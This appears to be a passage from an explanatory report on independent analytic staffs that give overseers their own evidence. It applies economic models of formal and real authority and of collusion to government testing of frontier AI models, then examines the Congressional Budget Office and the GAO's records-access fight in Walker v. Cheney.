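# Independent analytic staff for overseers: from the Congressional Budget Office to government AI testing institutes

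## Why an overseer's authority depends on who holds the information

An independent analytic staff is a group of experts who gather and assess evidence for an overseer. An overseer is any person or body, such as a legislature, minister or regulator, with the right to approve, forbid or correct a decision that somebody else proposes. The staff's purpose is to let the overseer judge a proposal without relying on the people who made it for every fact, and it makes no decisions itself. The US Congress employs staffs of this kind to estimate the cost of bills and to audit federal agencies, and since 2023 several governments have set up bodies that test advanced AI models.

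A commerce secretary might have the legal power to block the release of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models in existence at the time, but no analytic staff of her own. The company that trained the model, a frontier developer, sends her a report of its own tests, which concludes that release is safe. She has no access to the model, nobody who could rerun the tests, and no way to tell which results the company left out. She could refuse, but she would usually approve the release because she would have no evidence to defend a refusal and might be holding back a harmless and useful product.

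Versions of this law are now before the US Congress. Three proposals would each let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on who does the testing, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations. Senate leaders had already faced a dispute over who would run the safety tests under a September draft that would let the government block certain releases, subject to challenge in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

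### Formal and real authority

Economists have two terms for the secretary's position. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, defined formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Different people often hold these two kinds of authority. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions send up. At each step, the person with the right to refuse could do so, but doesn't because the person below knows much more and has fairly similar goals.

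The secretary therefore relies on the party she oversees for the facts she needs to judge it. This information dependence is strong in frontier AI. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose during development and how the model performed on internal evaluations, but they do not disclose much of this, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. Some of the secrecy has legitimate reasons, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping models secure. Models that a company uses only in-house are even harder to oversee. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators cannot independently establish which internal systems exist, so even a legal power to request information may fail, because the regulator must first know whom to ask. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy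 groups wrote to Senate leaders that companies control how far voluntary transparency goes.

### The Aghion–Tirole model

Aghion and Tirole turned the distinction into a small mathematical model, which can be used to examine how much an overseer gains by finding things out for itself. The model has two parties, a principal (here the overseer) and an agent (here the developer).

The developer can carry out one of several projects or do nothing, which is worth zero to both the developer and the overseer. For a new AI model, the projects might be different release plans, such as releasing it to everyone at once or only to vetted customers, with or without a particular safeguard. At first, neither side can tell the plans apart, and at least one would turn out so badly that neither would want to pick at random.

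Both sides then investigate. With probability *e*, the developer learns what every plan is worth, and otherwise it learns nothing. The same is true of the overseer, with probability *E*. Either can raise its own probability by working harder, but each further increase takes more effort. Afterwards the developer recommends a plan and the overseer, who holds formal authority, decides.

If the overseer has learned the payoffs, it picks the plan it likes best, which is worth *B* to it, whatever the developer recommended. If only the developer has learned them, the developer recommends its own favourite. On average this plan is worth *αB* to the overseer, where *α* is a number above 0 and no greater than 1 that measures how far the two sides' interests agree. The overseer could turn the plan down, but its alternatives are to do nothing, for zero, or to choose blind, for less than zero. So it approves.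 If neither side has learned anything, the developer admits its ignorance and nothing happens. Before subtracting the cost of its own effort, the overseer can therefore expect

*EB + (1 − E)eαB*

The part *EB* comes from decisions the overseer makes when it is informed, and the rest comes from approvals it gives because it has no better option. The developer in effect decides with probability *(1 − E)e*, which is its real authority, although it has no formal authority.

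To illustrate the sizes involved with invented numbers, let *B* be 100, *α* 0.6 and *e* 0.9. The table compares an overseer that finds out nothing for itself (*E* = 0) with one whose staff raises *E* to 0.36.

| Case | *E* | *e* | Overseer expects | Developer in effect decides | Nobody knows, nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No staff | 0 | 0.9 | 54 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Staff, developer's effort unchanged | 0.36 | 0.9 | 70.56 | 0.576 | 0.064 |
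| Staff, developer's effort falls | 0.36 | 0.7 | 62.88 | 0.448 | 0.192 |

Without a staff, the overseer gets 54 and the developer settles nine decisions in ten. With one, the overseer gets 36 from its informed choices and 34.56 from approving the developer's proposals when it is uninformed, for a total of 70.56, and the developer's share of decisions drops to 0.576. The staff is therefore worth 16.56 per decision before its cost, even though the overseer remains uninformed almost two times in three. This value depends heavily on *α*, which measures how closely the two sides' interests agree. Knowing the payoffs replaces an expected 54 with a certain 100, so each 0.1 increase in the probability of knowing them is worth 4.6. If *α* were 0.9, the same increase would be worth only 1.9, so an overseer that can trust the developer has little reason to pay for a staff.

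The table's last row shows the main drawback of closer control. In the model, the developer investigates to get its favourite plan through, and it succeeds only when the overseer has learned nothing. Raising *E* from 0 to 0.36 therefore removes 36% of the developer's reward for investigating, so it puts in less effort. If that effort, *e*, falls to 0.7, the overseer's expected payoff drops to 62.88, eliminating nearly half of the gain from having a staff. *e* would have to fall much further, to about 0.47, before the overseer was no better off than without a staff.

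The seriousness of this drawback depends on what the staff is checking. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with monitoring, where both sides know beforehand which actions are wrong, such as cheating on taxes or embezzling, and more checking makes people behave better. A developer that leaves bad results out of a report it has promised to make in full is doing something both sides already know is wrong, so closer checking should improve its conduct. A developer working out how to test for a danger that nobody has yet measured is showing initiative, which an overbearing overseer may discourage. Frontier AI oversight involves both, so the fall from 0.9 to 0.7 is a possibility to watch for, but the model does not show that it is constant.

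There is a second drawback, which may matter more for AI. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the party under oversight volunteers information that makes the overseer's own investigation easier only if it gains more from an informed overseer's choice than it loses by no longer getting its own way. This means that *β*, the share of its best payoff that the developer keeps when the overseer chooses, must exceed *e*. If *β* is 0.6, like *α*, and *e* is 0.9, the developer does not share. If nobody can overrule the developer, sharing always benefits it in the basic model, though Aghion and Tirole doubt that this result would hold in richer versions. Companies may therefore give a testing body voluntary access while its overseer has no formal authority, then withdraw that access once the overseer can use the body's findings to stop a release.

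An overseer that knows nothing still has some leverage. If one of the developer's plausible plans would harm it, the overseer can withhold approval until the developer produces evidence ruling that plan out. This works only with what economists call hard information, which the recipient can verify without effort or expense once they have it. Safety test results are seldom hard information for a minister, but they may become so for a staff that can rerun the test.

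Time pressure also favours the developer. When delay is costly, the overseer in the model investigates briefly or not at all, and approves more often. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved and then usually have to accept it. Overload has a similar effect, because an overseer responsible for many decisions has little time to learn about any one of them. A permanent staff helps with both problems, since it can specialise and start work before the proposal arrives.

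### When the staff has interests of its own

So far the staff has appeared only as a higher value of *E*. But the staff are people, and the overseer cannot directly observe whether they look hard or report honestly. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985), a working paper published in a journal the following year, studies a hierarchy with a supervisor between the principal and the agent. Its examples include a defence department between the government and a contractor, and an auditor between a bank and a firm.

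The argument uses the example of a factory where a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner sees only that the parts arrive, but a production engineer inspects a sample and reports how many are bad. If the worker and engineer can't make side deals, the owner can easily solve the problem by paying the engineer a fixed salary, which leaves no reason to lie, and setting the worker's pay according to the report. The owner then knows as much as the engineer does, and the only added cost is the engineer's salary.

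Now suppose that the worker and the engineer can exchange favours that the owner cannot see. A bad report costs the worker money, so the two are jointly better off if the engineer reports few faults, and they can split the gain. Tying the engineer's pay to the report only gives them another reason to agree on a convenient one. In this extreme case the owner cannot get any information, however much the owner pays, and would do better not to hire the engineer. Tirole says this complete failure is special to the example. If the owner can observe some outcome related to the true quality of the parts, tying the engineer's pay to that outcome can restore some of the value of supervision.

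Tirole expects that most of the favours will not be money. The paper cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers, and that management could hardly get reliable information from these foremen. For staff who examine AI companies, the favours might be the prospect of a well-paid job or good relations with people they see every week. Access can also be a favour. Where a developer can withdraw it at will, evaluators who publish a damaging report risk losing it.

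This kind of corruption can be hard to see from outside because it may leave no false report. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cases where the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring altogether. If its staff report no problems, an overseer then cannot tell whether there were none or whether nobody looked.

This literature suggests two remedies for collusion: rotating supervisors and having them report evidence that others can check. Long relationships make it easier to sustain an exchange of favours, and Tirole uses this to explain why organisations bring in consulting firms and why governments maintain independent corps of civil servants who move from post to post. But someone who moves every two years may never learn a company's systems well, and frontier models are not easy to learn. Kessler (2000), in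 *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, showed for one such three-layer model that the possibility of collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor's report is hard information. A staff whose results others can check has less room to distort them.

In Tirole's model the principal always wants the truth, but real overseers may not. A minister who has already promised a quick approval may prefer a staff that finds nothing, and may control its budget, its leadership and the release of its reports. The staff then needs protection from the minister as well as from the company it is examining.

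### Three things that must go right

*E* can be split into three parts. Suppose a staff has the people, skills and equipment to reach the right answer in 80% of cases when it can see what it needs. If it sees what it needs half the time, and 90% of what it finds reaches the overseer undistorted, then *E* = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36, the value in the table. This split is an illustration that appears in neither Aghion and Tirole nor Tirole, and the three figures are not estimates of any real body.

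Because the factors multiply, the overseer gains most by fixing the weakest one, so hiring more experts is a poor use of money for a staff that lacks access half the time. With the developer's effort held at 0.9, perfect skill would raise *E* to 0.45 and the overseer's payoff from 70.56 to 74.7. Perfectly faithful reporting would raise the payoff to 72.4. Full access would double *E* to 0.72 and raise the payoff to 87.12.

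Multiplying the factors also assumes that each one is the chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded, and that every step is indispensable, so that a zero anywhere gives zero overall. In practice, skill can partly make up for poor access, since a good evaluator may infer much from a few hours with a model. The factors can also move together, since a company under suspicion might both restrict access and press for a softer report. Finally, multiplying counts a distorted report as if the overseer had learned nothing. False reassurance can be worse than no report, because an overseer that knows it is ignorant may ask for more evidence.

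### When release is the default

The model fits AI badly in one respect. In the model, when neither side has learned anything, nothing happens and nobody is worse off, but in practice a developer may release a frontier AI system anyway. The US executive order of June 2026 expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance for new AI models and relies largely on voluntary reviews, according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. Practice has since moved away from the order's text. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the arrangement in place by October a de facto licensing system, run under a framework that the administration had not published.

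Models can also be released by default under a compulsory testing scheme. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed US framework that would require models to be tested before release or use by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre (CAISSI since autumn 2026). The centre could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as binding as the centre's capacity allowed, since the centre would need enough people and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

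Now suppose that a model is released by default when nobody knows anything about it, at an average loss to the overseer of 200, and that the earlier numbers otherwise hold. Without a staff, this happens 10% of the time, and the overseer's payoff falls from 54 to 34. With a staff and the same effort by the developer, it happens 6.4% of the time, and the payoff is 57.76. The staff is now worth 23.76 instead of 16.56, because it also prevents some releases made in ignorance. But if the developer responds to the staff's arrival by cutting its effort to 0.7, nobody knows anything in 19.2% of cases and the payoff is 24.48, which is worse than having no staff. Release by default therefore makes the staff more valuable to the overseer, but the overseer also loses more if the staff's work replaces the developer's own testing. A rule that holds back every model until somebody has tested it would remove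 this danger, but it would delay some harmless models.

Aghion and Tirole do consider an arrangement closer to release by default, which they call contingent delegation. The agent may start a project without prior approval, and the principal may stop it later, at a cost. The principal therefore has reason to intervene only when the harm exceeds that cost. The cost may be high for an AI model that customers have already built into their products. Stopping the model may be impossible if the developer has published its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Information about a model is therefore less useful to an overseer after release than before it.

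The model also assumes that the developer's favourite plan does the overseer at least some good. But a release could be profitable for a company and seriously harmful to the public. An overseer that feared this and had the power to refuse releases would reject any it could not check. It would block good releases along with harmful ones until it had staff who could tell them apart.

### Four questions about any analytic staff

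The answers to four questions determine whether a particular staff gives its overseer real authority. The same questions apply to budget analysts, bank examiners and people who test AI models.

The first is capacity, meaning whether the staff has the people, skills, money and computing power to reach its own conclusions in the time available. Staff numbers are a poor guide to capacity if the best specialists all work for the companies under examination.

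The second is about access. A staff may have an access right (a legally enforceable claim to records, systems, premises or people), or it may depend on permission. Even a right is of little use if the staff cannot find out what there is to ask for, or if the decision is made before the right can be enforced.

Independence, the third, keeps reporting faithful. It depends on who appoints and can remove the head of the staff, who sets the staff's budget, and who decides whether to publish its findings. These arrangements have to protect the staff from pressure by both the overseen party and the overseer.

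The fourth question is what the overseer may legally do once it has the findings, and what happens if it does nothing. Aghion and Tirole assume a principal who can always overrule, but many of the bodies that now receive evidence about frontier models lack that power.

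## The Congressional Budget Office: giving Congress its own numbers

The US Congress has formal authority over federal spending, but until 1975 it had no agency of its own to estimate what a spending plan would cost. The Peterson Foundation notes that the president's Office of Management and Budget was then the main source of budgetary and economic information for the whole federal government. Members of Congress relied on the executive branch for this information and were often suspicious of it, according to Brookings.

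A fight over withheld money ended this arrangement. In 1972 President Richard Nixon impounded funds for various social programmes, refusing to spend money Congress had appropriated. According to the Tax Policy Center's *What is the history of the federal budget process?*, he argued that Congress had no process for controlling the budget as a whole, so deficits might grow irresponsibly unless the president could block funding. Congress responded to both the impoundments and the argument with the Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act, which Nixon signed in July 1974. Under the act, a president could ask to cancel spending but had to spend the money if Congress did not approve the request within 45 days (Joyce 2024). The act also gave each chamber a budget committee and created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which opened in February 1975 under the economist Alice Rivlin. In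 Roll Call's *The Budget Act Comes of Age* (2014), Rivlin said the whole idea of costing bills was to make Congress and the executive more conscious of what new laws cost.

### Staff, leadership and access to data

The CBO had 274 employees in March 2026 and a budget of about $74.8 million for the fiscal year. Its director, Phillip Swagel, gave these figures to a House subcommittee in *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations* and asked for $76.3 million for 2027, 85% of it for pay and benefits. The staff are mostly economists and budget analysts, and they make no policy recommendations.

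The president has no say in who runs the office. Under the U.S. Code's section on its *Establishment*, the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate appoint the director for four years, after hearing from both budget committees and without regard to party. Either chamber alone can remove the director by resolution, and the law does not require a reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Budget Office* reports that in practice the two budget committees have taken turns recommending a candidate. Its record of directors up to 2019 contains resignations and expired terms but no removals. These rules protect the office well from the president, but only custom protects it from Congress, which also sets its budget every year.

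Executive agencies must give CBO any available material that its director considers necessary for the office's work. Analysts often get what they need by asking, but confidential records usually require a formal agreement with the agency that holds them. CBO's *The Congressional Budget Office's Access to Data From Federal Agencies* (2021) reported that such an agreement took CBO staff between 5 and 60 hours of work and took anywhere from less than a month to five years to conclude. A bill may come to a vote long before an agreement is ready, so the office uses restricted data mainly in long-term and recurring projects. Agencies were also more likely to delay when the request concerned the cost of a proposal they did not support.

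Congress strengthened the CBO's right to agency data in 2024. One agreement with the Social Security Administration had taken more than a year to negotiate, and the federal disaster agency had doubted whether it could legally share flood insurance data, according to the House Budget Committee's *H.R. 7032, The Congressional Budget Office Data Sharing Act*. Agencies could previously withhold anything that was illegal to disclose. They must now provide it, even without a written agreement, as long as the CBO keeps it as confidential as they would have to. A companion law lets agencies share personal records with the CBO without each person's consent, according to the Social Security Administration's notice, *President Signs S. 1549*. But Biden (2024), in *Statement on Signing the Congressional Budget Office Data Sharing Act*, wrote that he signed the act on the understanding that the executive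 could still negotiate over sensitive material. The act sets no penalty for an agency that stalls, and it does not let the CBO's director sue for records, a power the head of Congress's audit agency has.

An office can also lose access to data without anyone repealing its right to it. For years the Education Department gave the CBO income data on students with federal grants and loans. In summer 2024 the department began receiving some of this information directly from the tax authority, which made it federal tax information. The tax code does not allow the CBO to see such information for this purpose. Swagel told Congress that the change would significantly reduce the office's ability to analyse student aid from spring 2026, and asked for an amendment to the tax code.

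### From bill text to score

The CBO must estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee of either chamber approves. People in Congress call these estimates scores. The office scored more than 95% of these bills over the decade to 2017 and issued 740 estimates in 2017 alone, according to CBO's *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Baseline Projections and Cost Estimates*.

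Analysts start with the bill's text. If its meaning is unclear, they ask the staff of the committee responsible, but they draw their own conclusions. They then estimate how the bill would change the baseline, a ten-year projection of spending and revenue under current law. That change is the bill's score. For taxes on income, estates, payrolls and certain goods, the CBO must use estimates from the Joint Committee on Taxation, a separate congressional staff.

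Suppose a bill raises a student grant from $5,000 to $6,000 a year (the numbers are invented). In the baseline, 2 million students receive the grant, at a cost of $10 billion a year. If the analysts expect the larger grant to attract 100,000 more students, the programme will cost 2.1 million × $6,000 = $12.6 billion, so the bill adds $2.6 billion a year. If they expect 300,000 more, it adds $3.8 billion. Almost all the skill in making the estimate lies in predicting how many students will respond, which is why losing the income data matters.

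The analysts aim for the middle of the range of likely outcomes and publish one figure for each year. The document also describes the bill's main provisions, the basis of the estimate and its data sources, as the National Taxpayers Union explains. It reports whether the bill would impose costs on state and local governments or private firms.

Much of the office's work happens earlier and is never published as a score. The CBO (2026) reports that it answered thousands of requests for technical help during the 2025 reconciliation process, which produced that year's tax and spending law, and that it analysed 2,809 amendments to the annual defence bill. A committee can learn that a draft costs too much and change it before the estimate becomes public.

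### Why scores bind

A score is more than advice because the budget rules refer to it. Congress sets limits on spending and deficits in an annual budget plan. When a bill's estimated cost exceeds a limit, a member can raise a point of order, a formal objection that the bill breaks a rule. In the Senate, it usually takes 60 of the 100 votes to set such an objection aside, so a bill with 52 supporters can fail because of its score. In the House, a simple majority can waive most of these objections when it sets the terms of debate.

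Reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by simple majority. Under this procedure, a provision can also be struck out if it would increase deficits after the years covered by the budget plan, unless other provisions from the same committee offset the increase. Drafters often make tax cuts expire to avoid this.

The CBO does not rule on these objections. By law, the budget committees determine the estimates used to enforce the rules. They normally adopt the CBO's numbers but do not have to. Members also sometimes vote on a bill before the CBO has published an estimate. The House passed its health care bill in early May 2017, but the CBO did not publish its estimate of that version until May 24, the day Waxman (2017) published a history of the office's estimates.

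### The Clinton health plan

In 1993 President Bill Clinton proposed health insurance for all Americans, with employers paying much of the cost and most people buying insurance through regional purchasing bodies called health alliances. The administration estimated that the plan would reduce federal deficits by about $59 billion from 1995 to 2000. In *An Analysis of the Administration's Health Proposal* (1994), the CBO projected that the plan would increase deficits by about $74 billion over the same years, a difference of $133 billion. The CBO expected premiums to be about 15% higher than the administration did, which would make the plan's subsidies more expensive.

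The CBO's classification of the premiums did at least as much political damage. It concluded that they were compulsory payments under federal law and so belonged in the government's accounts, though shown separately. This did not change what any family would pay, but it made the plan look like the huge expansion of government that its opponents already said it was.

The analysis was partly favorable to the plan. It projected that national health spending in 2004 would be $150 billion, or 7%, lower than under existing policy. But Congress now had figures that the White House did not control, and the administration could no longer present deficit reduction as an agreed fact. Campaigns by business groups and insurers and divisions among Democrats also hurt the plan, and neither chamber had passed a health bill when Senate leaders gave up in September 1994.

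### The 2025 tax and spending law

The largest recent dispute concerned the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which extended tax cuts from 2017, added new ones and cut spending on health care and food aid. In June 2025 the CBO estimated that the House version would add $2.4 trillion to deficits over ten years, or $3.0 trillion with interest on the extra debt. President Trump said Democrats controlled the office and complained that it assumed too little economic growth. Its director, Swagel, had been a Treasury official under President George W. Bush, a Republican.

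The complaint about growth could be partly tested, because the usual score leaves out a bill's effects on the size of the economy. Later that month the CBO published an estimate that included them. It projected that faster growth would reduce the added deficits by $85 billion, but higher interest rates would raise the cost of existing debt by $441 billion, so the total would rise from $2.4 trillion to $2.8 trillion. The office has since published its modelling methods for the final law in *Key Methods That CBO Used to Estimate the Macroeconomic Effects* (2026).

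In the Senate, the dispute moved to the baseline, the assumption about what would happen without the bill. Many of the 2017 tax cuts were due to expire at the end of 2025, so extending them was expensive compared with current law. Republican leaders used a baseline that assumed the cuts would continue anyway, which made extending them free. At their request, the CBO scored the Senate bill both ways. The bill added about $3.3 trillion to deficits against current law and reduced them by about $0.5 trillion against the leaders' baseline. The $3.8 trillion difference came entirely from the choice of baseline.

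The chair of the Senate Budget Committee used his power over estimates to choose the second figure for enforcement. The bill then passed 51 to 50. The CBO's final estimate under current law was $3.4 trillion.

The office did affect the law's contents, since its staff told drafters what their options would cost. Swagel credits this help with keeping committee meetings on schedule. The office also published an estimate that the law's supporters disliked but could not suppress. However, it could not make that estimate count under the Senate's rules. An estimate constrains a majority only while the majority accepts the baseline behind it, and in 2025 accepting the office's baseline would have endangered the bill.

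### Evidence on performance

The CBO publishes reviews of its own errors. In its June 2024 projections for fiscal year 2025, it underestimated revenues by 6% and spending by 2% (about $140 billion), and it overestimated the deficit by 0.7% of GDP. One year of errors is little evidence about bias, and errors in the baseline are a poor guide to errors in scores, the CBO's estimates of a single law's effect. Scores usually can't be checked against what happened, because nobody observes the same years without the law.

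Brookings' *The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act at 50* calls the CBO arguably the act's most successful reform, and more influential than even its most optimistic founders might have expected. The CBO's effect on budget discipline is harder to see. Federal debt has grown enormously since 1975, and knowing the cost of a deficit does not stop legislators who want to run one.

Government budget forecasts tend to be too optimistic. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries and found that governments overestimated their budget balances by an average of 0.2% of GDP one year ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. Economists call bodies like the CBO fiscal councils, though many of them only review a government's forecasts. *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in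 the Eurozone* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) found that having an independent institution produce budget forecasts reduced this optimism in euro countries whose deficits already exceeded the European limit of 3% of GDP. Those governments had the strongest motive to predict a quick improvement.

In *Independent Fiscal Councils*, Beetsma and colleagues (2019) used an International Monetary Fund dataset to link fiscal councils to more accurate, less optimistic forecasts and better compliance with fiscal rules, though they called their evidence tentative. The design of a council also seems to matter. In *Strengthening Post-Crisis Fiscal Credibility*, Debrun and Kinda (2014) linked better results to councils that were independent in their operations, visible in public debate, and responsible for forecasts and for monitoring fiscal rules.

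None of these studies could assign councils at random. Countries that already take budgets seriously may be more likely to create one, which would produce some of the same correlations. The evidence that councils improve forecasts is fairly good, but the evidence that they reduce deficits is weaker.

### Does the CBO steer policy?

Some critics object more to the CBO's influence than to its errors. A score is a single figure, not a range, so a bill can fail a budget test by an amount much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. The ten-year window favours policies with delayed costs and penalises those with delayed savings. Drafters also drop provisions that score badly, even if they think the CBO's model is wrong.

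The CBO's main reply is that it has no plausible alternative to taking each bill as written, including expiry dates that few people expect to hold. Otherwise it would have to predict what future Congresses will do. This is convincing up to a point, since an office that guessed at politicians' intentions would soon be in a political fight over every guess. But politicians can still exploit a neutral convention. The 2017 tax cuts looked cheaper because they were temporary, and in 2025 their supporters argued that extending them should be counted as costing nothing. Under budget rules, a bill can pass or fail on a single figure, and Congress could make those rules less rigid without changing anything at the CBO.

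The office has also been criticized for secrecy. In 2026 the Daily Caller News Foundation reported on a study that objected to the office helping shape legislation while being exempt from freedom-of-information law. The article overstated the CBO's budget about a thousandfold, at $75.8 billion, but the exemption is real. The office has put data, code and documentation in 24 public repositories, so outsiders can check some of its methods, but they cannot see the advice it gives privately on drafts. Members of Congress might stop asking for that advice if it became public.

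### The office in late 2026

The CBO still contradicts the White House. According to the American Action Forum, deficits under the president's 2027 budget would be $7.7 trillion higher from 2026 to 2036 with the CBO's assumptions than with those of the president's budget office.

The CBO's resources are tight. An intruder gained access to some of its emails in fall 2025, and the office expected to spend more than $7.1 million on cybersecurity in fiscal year 2026. Congress covered $2.75 million of the unexpected cost, and Swagel said the office would have to shrink to about 268 positions to absorb the rest and higher payroll costs. He has asked for enough money to fund 285 positions in 2027. *CBO's Backlog of Congressional Cost Estimates Surges 40% in Six Months* (2026), published on the blog Bureaucracy Times, reports that the number of bills awaiting a cost estimate grew by 40% in six months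 to 395, even though the CBO's output rose in the latest quarter. The blog's figure does not show how many of those bills were likely to reach a vote, and the CBO says it almost always finishes an estimate before the vote.

Swagel's term ends on January 3, 2027, according to the House Budget Committee (2023), which announced his reappointment with praise from both parties. *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported in November that Republicans were about to lose control of Congress, so Democratic leaders may choose his successor. Swagel can stay until a successor is chosen, which could take a while. After Rudolph Penner left in April 1987, acting directors ran the office for nearly two years.

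## The Government Accountability Office: a legal right to records and its limits

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Unlike the CBO, it can sue an agency that withholds records, and it is about twelve times as large. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), its acting head, Orice Williams Brown, reported 3,353 full-time posts and a budget of $903 million for fiscal year 2026.

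Congress created the office, originally the General Accounting Office, in the Budget and Accounting Act of 1921. Until then, Treasury officials had audited federal spending, so the executive branch was checking its own accounts. The same act created the president's budget bureau, now the Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

The GAO's head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term and has much more protection from removal than the CBO's director. The president nominates the comptroller general and the Senate confirms the nominee, but only Congress can remove the comptroller general, by impeachment or by a joint resolution. A joint resolution requires a listed cause, such as neglect of duty or malfeasance, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

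Congress's role in removing the comptroller general also limits what the GAO may do. In 1985 Congress gave the comptroller general final authority over automatic spending cuts. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), ruling that an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. The GAO can therefore find that an agency is withholding money illegally but cannot order the agency to spend it.

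### How the access right works

Under the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, every agency must give the comptroller general the information he or she requires about its activities and finances, and GAO staff may inspect its records. The right dates from 1921, but Congress added a procedure for enforcing it only in 1980. The procedure starts when an agency does not produce a record within a reasonable time.

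| Step | Timing |
|---|---|
| The comptroller general writes to the head of the agency, stating the legal authority and the reason for the request | Day 0 |
| The agency head must describe any record the agency is withholding and explain why | Within 20 days |
| The comptroller general may report the refusal to Congress, the president, OMB's director, the attorney general and the agency head | After those 20 days |
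| The president or OMB's director may block a lawsuit by certificate | Within 20 days of the report |
| The comptroller general may sue in the federal district court in Washington | More than 20 days after the report |

If the agency disobeys a court order to produce the record, the court can punish it for contempt. But the comptroller general cannot sue for records about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or for records that another statute specifically keeps from the GAO.

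The certificate covers a wider range of records. The president or OMB's director must certify that the record falls under the freedom-of-information exemptions for internal deliberations or law enforcement, and that disclosure could reasonably be expected to impair the government's operations substantially. They cannot delegate this decision and must explain it in full, but nothing in the section stops OMB's director from issuing a certificate for OMB's own records. The certificate blocks the GAO's lawsuit but does not cancel the agency's duty to hand over the record, so an agency can break the law without any court being able to hear the GAO's complaint.

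### Walker v. Cheney

The GAO tested its right to sue in a case against the vice president. In January 2001 President George W. Bush set up an energy policy task force, with Vice President Dick Cheney as chairman and six department heads among its members. In *Walker v Cheney*, Halstead traces the dispute to reports that the group's meetings had included people from outside government. House Democrats Henry Waxman and John Dingell asked the administration about the meetings and also wrote to the GAO.

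The GAO at first wanted notes and minutes as well, but it dropped that request before suing. It still wanted to know who had attended the meetings, when they took place, what they were about, how the task force chose whom to consult, and what it had spent. Cheney refused. Bush or OMB's director could have blocked a suit by issuing a certificate, but neither did. The comptroller general, David Walker, sued on February 22, 2002. According to FindLaw, he feared that letting the refusal stand could produce "a pattern of records access denials".

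Judge John Bates dismissed the case on December 9, 2002, without deciding whether the GAO was entitled to the records. Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury that a court can remedy. The Congressional Research Service's *Walker v. Cheney* explains that Bates found no such injury to Walker, either personally or as head of the GAO. Bates also noted that no chamber or committee of Congress had subpoenaed the records or authorised the suit. According to CBS News' *Judge Cans GAO Lawsuit Against Veep*, he wrote that no court had ever granted what the comptroller general was seeking.

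A House document, *Flaws in the District Court Decision in GAO's Lawsuit*, objected that the attorney general also has only an institutional interest in enforcing criminal law, yet nobody doubts the attorney general's standing. The comparison is imperfect, because the attorney general belongs to the executive branch, which the Constitution charges with enforcing the law, while the GAO works for Congress. But Congress had written the GAO's right to sue into law, and the ruling left that right with little force against an official willing to fight in court.

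Walker announced on February 7, 2003, that he would not appeal. He still thought the ruling was wrong, but he said that an appeal would take several years and a lot of resources, and that the decision applied only to the facts of this case. Losing on appeal would also have bound every later case in Washington, whereas the district court's ruling did not bind other judges. When the GAO published its report on the task force that August, it could not determine how far outside groups had influenced the energy policy.

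Congress responded 14 years later with the GAO Access and Oversight Act of 2017. The act amended the access law to authorise the comptroller general to obtain the agency records that the job requires, including by suing. Courts must recognise this authorisation until Congress repeals it. This addresses Bates's point that Congress had not authorised the suit, and it means the GAO need not seek a vote for each suit. A judge may still dismiss a suit on the ground that the comptroller general has suffered no injury, because standing is a constitutional requirement that Congress cannot waive.

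### What a right to sue is worth

Whether the GAO should sue depends on its chances in court and on how other agencies would react. Suppose, using invented numbers, that winning a record is worth 100 to the GAO, a lawsuit costs 10, and losing does a further 120 in harm because other agencies learn they can refuse too. With an even chance of winning, the expected value of suing is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 120 − 10 = −20. The GAO would do better to drop the matter, and an agency that knows this can refuse without much risk.

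Dropping the matter may also encourage refusals, as Walker argued. If that effect counts as a loss of 40, suing loses less and the GAO should sue. But if its chance of winning falls from 50% to 30%, the expected result of suing drops to −64, and dropping the matter is better again. The 2002 ruling therefore weakened the GAO's position in every later dispute, including those that never reached a court.

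Delay makes the right even less useful. The GAO must wait at least 40 days after its written request before suing, and the court then took more than nine months to dismiss Walker's case on a preliminary question. Such delays may be tolerable in an audit of last year's spending, but they are far too long for a decision an agency will make next month.

The right still helps in negotiations, especially if Congress takes the GAO's side. The Education Department under President Biden regularly delayed giving the GAO information it was legally entitled to, according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026), and members of Congress had to intervene. The auditors then identified errors in the rollout of a student aid form that led to 432,000 fewer people applying.

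### Recommendations and savings

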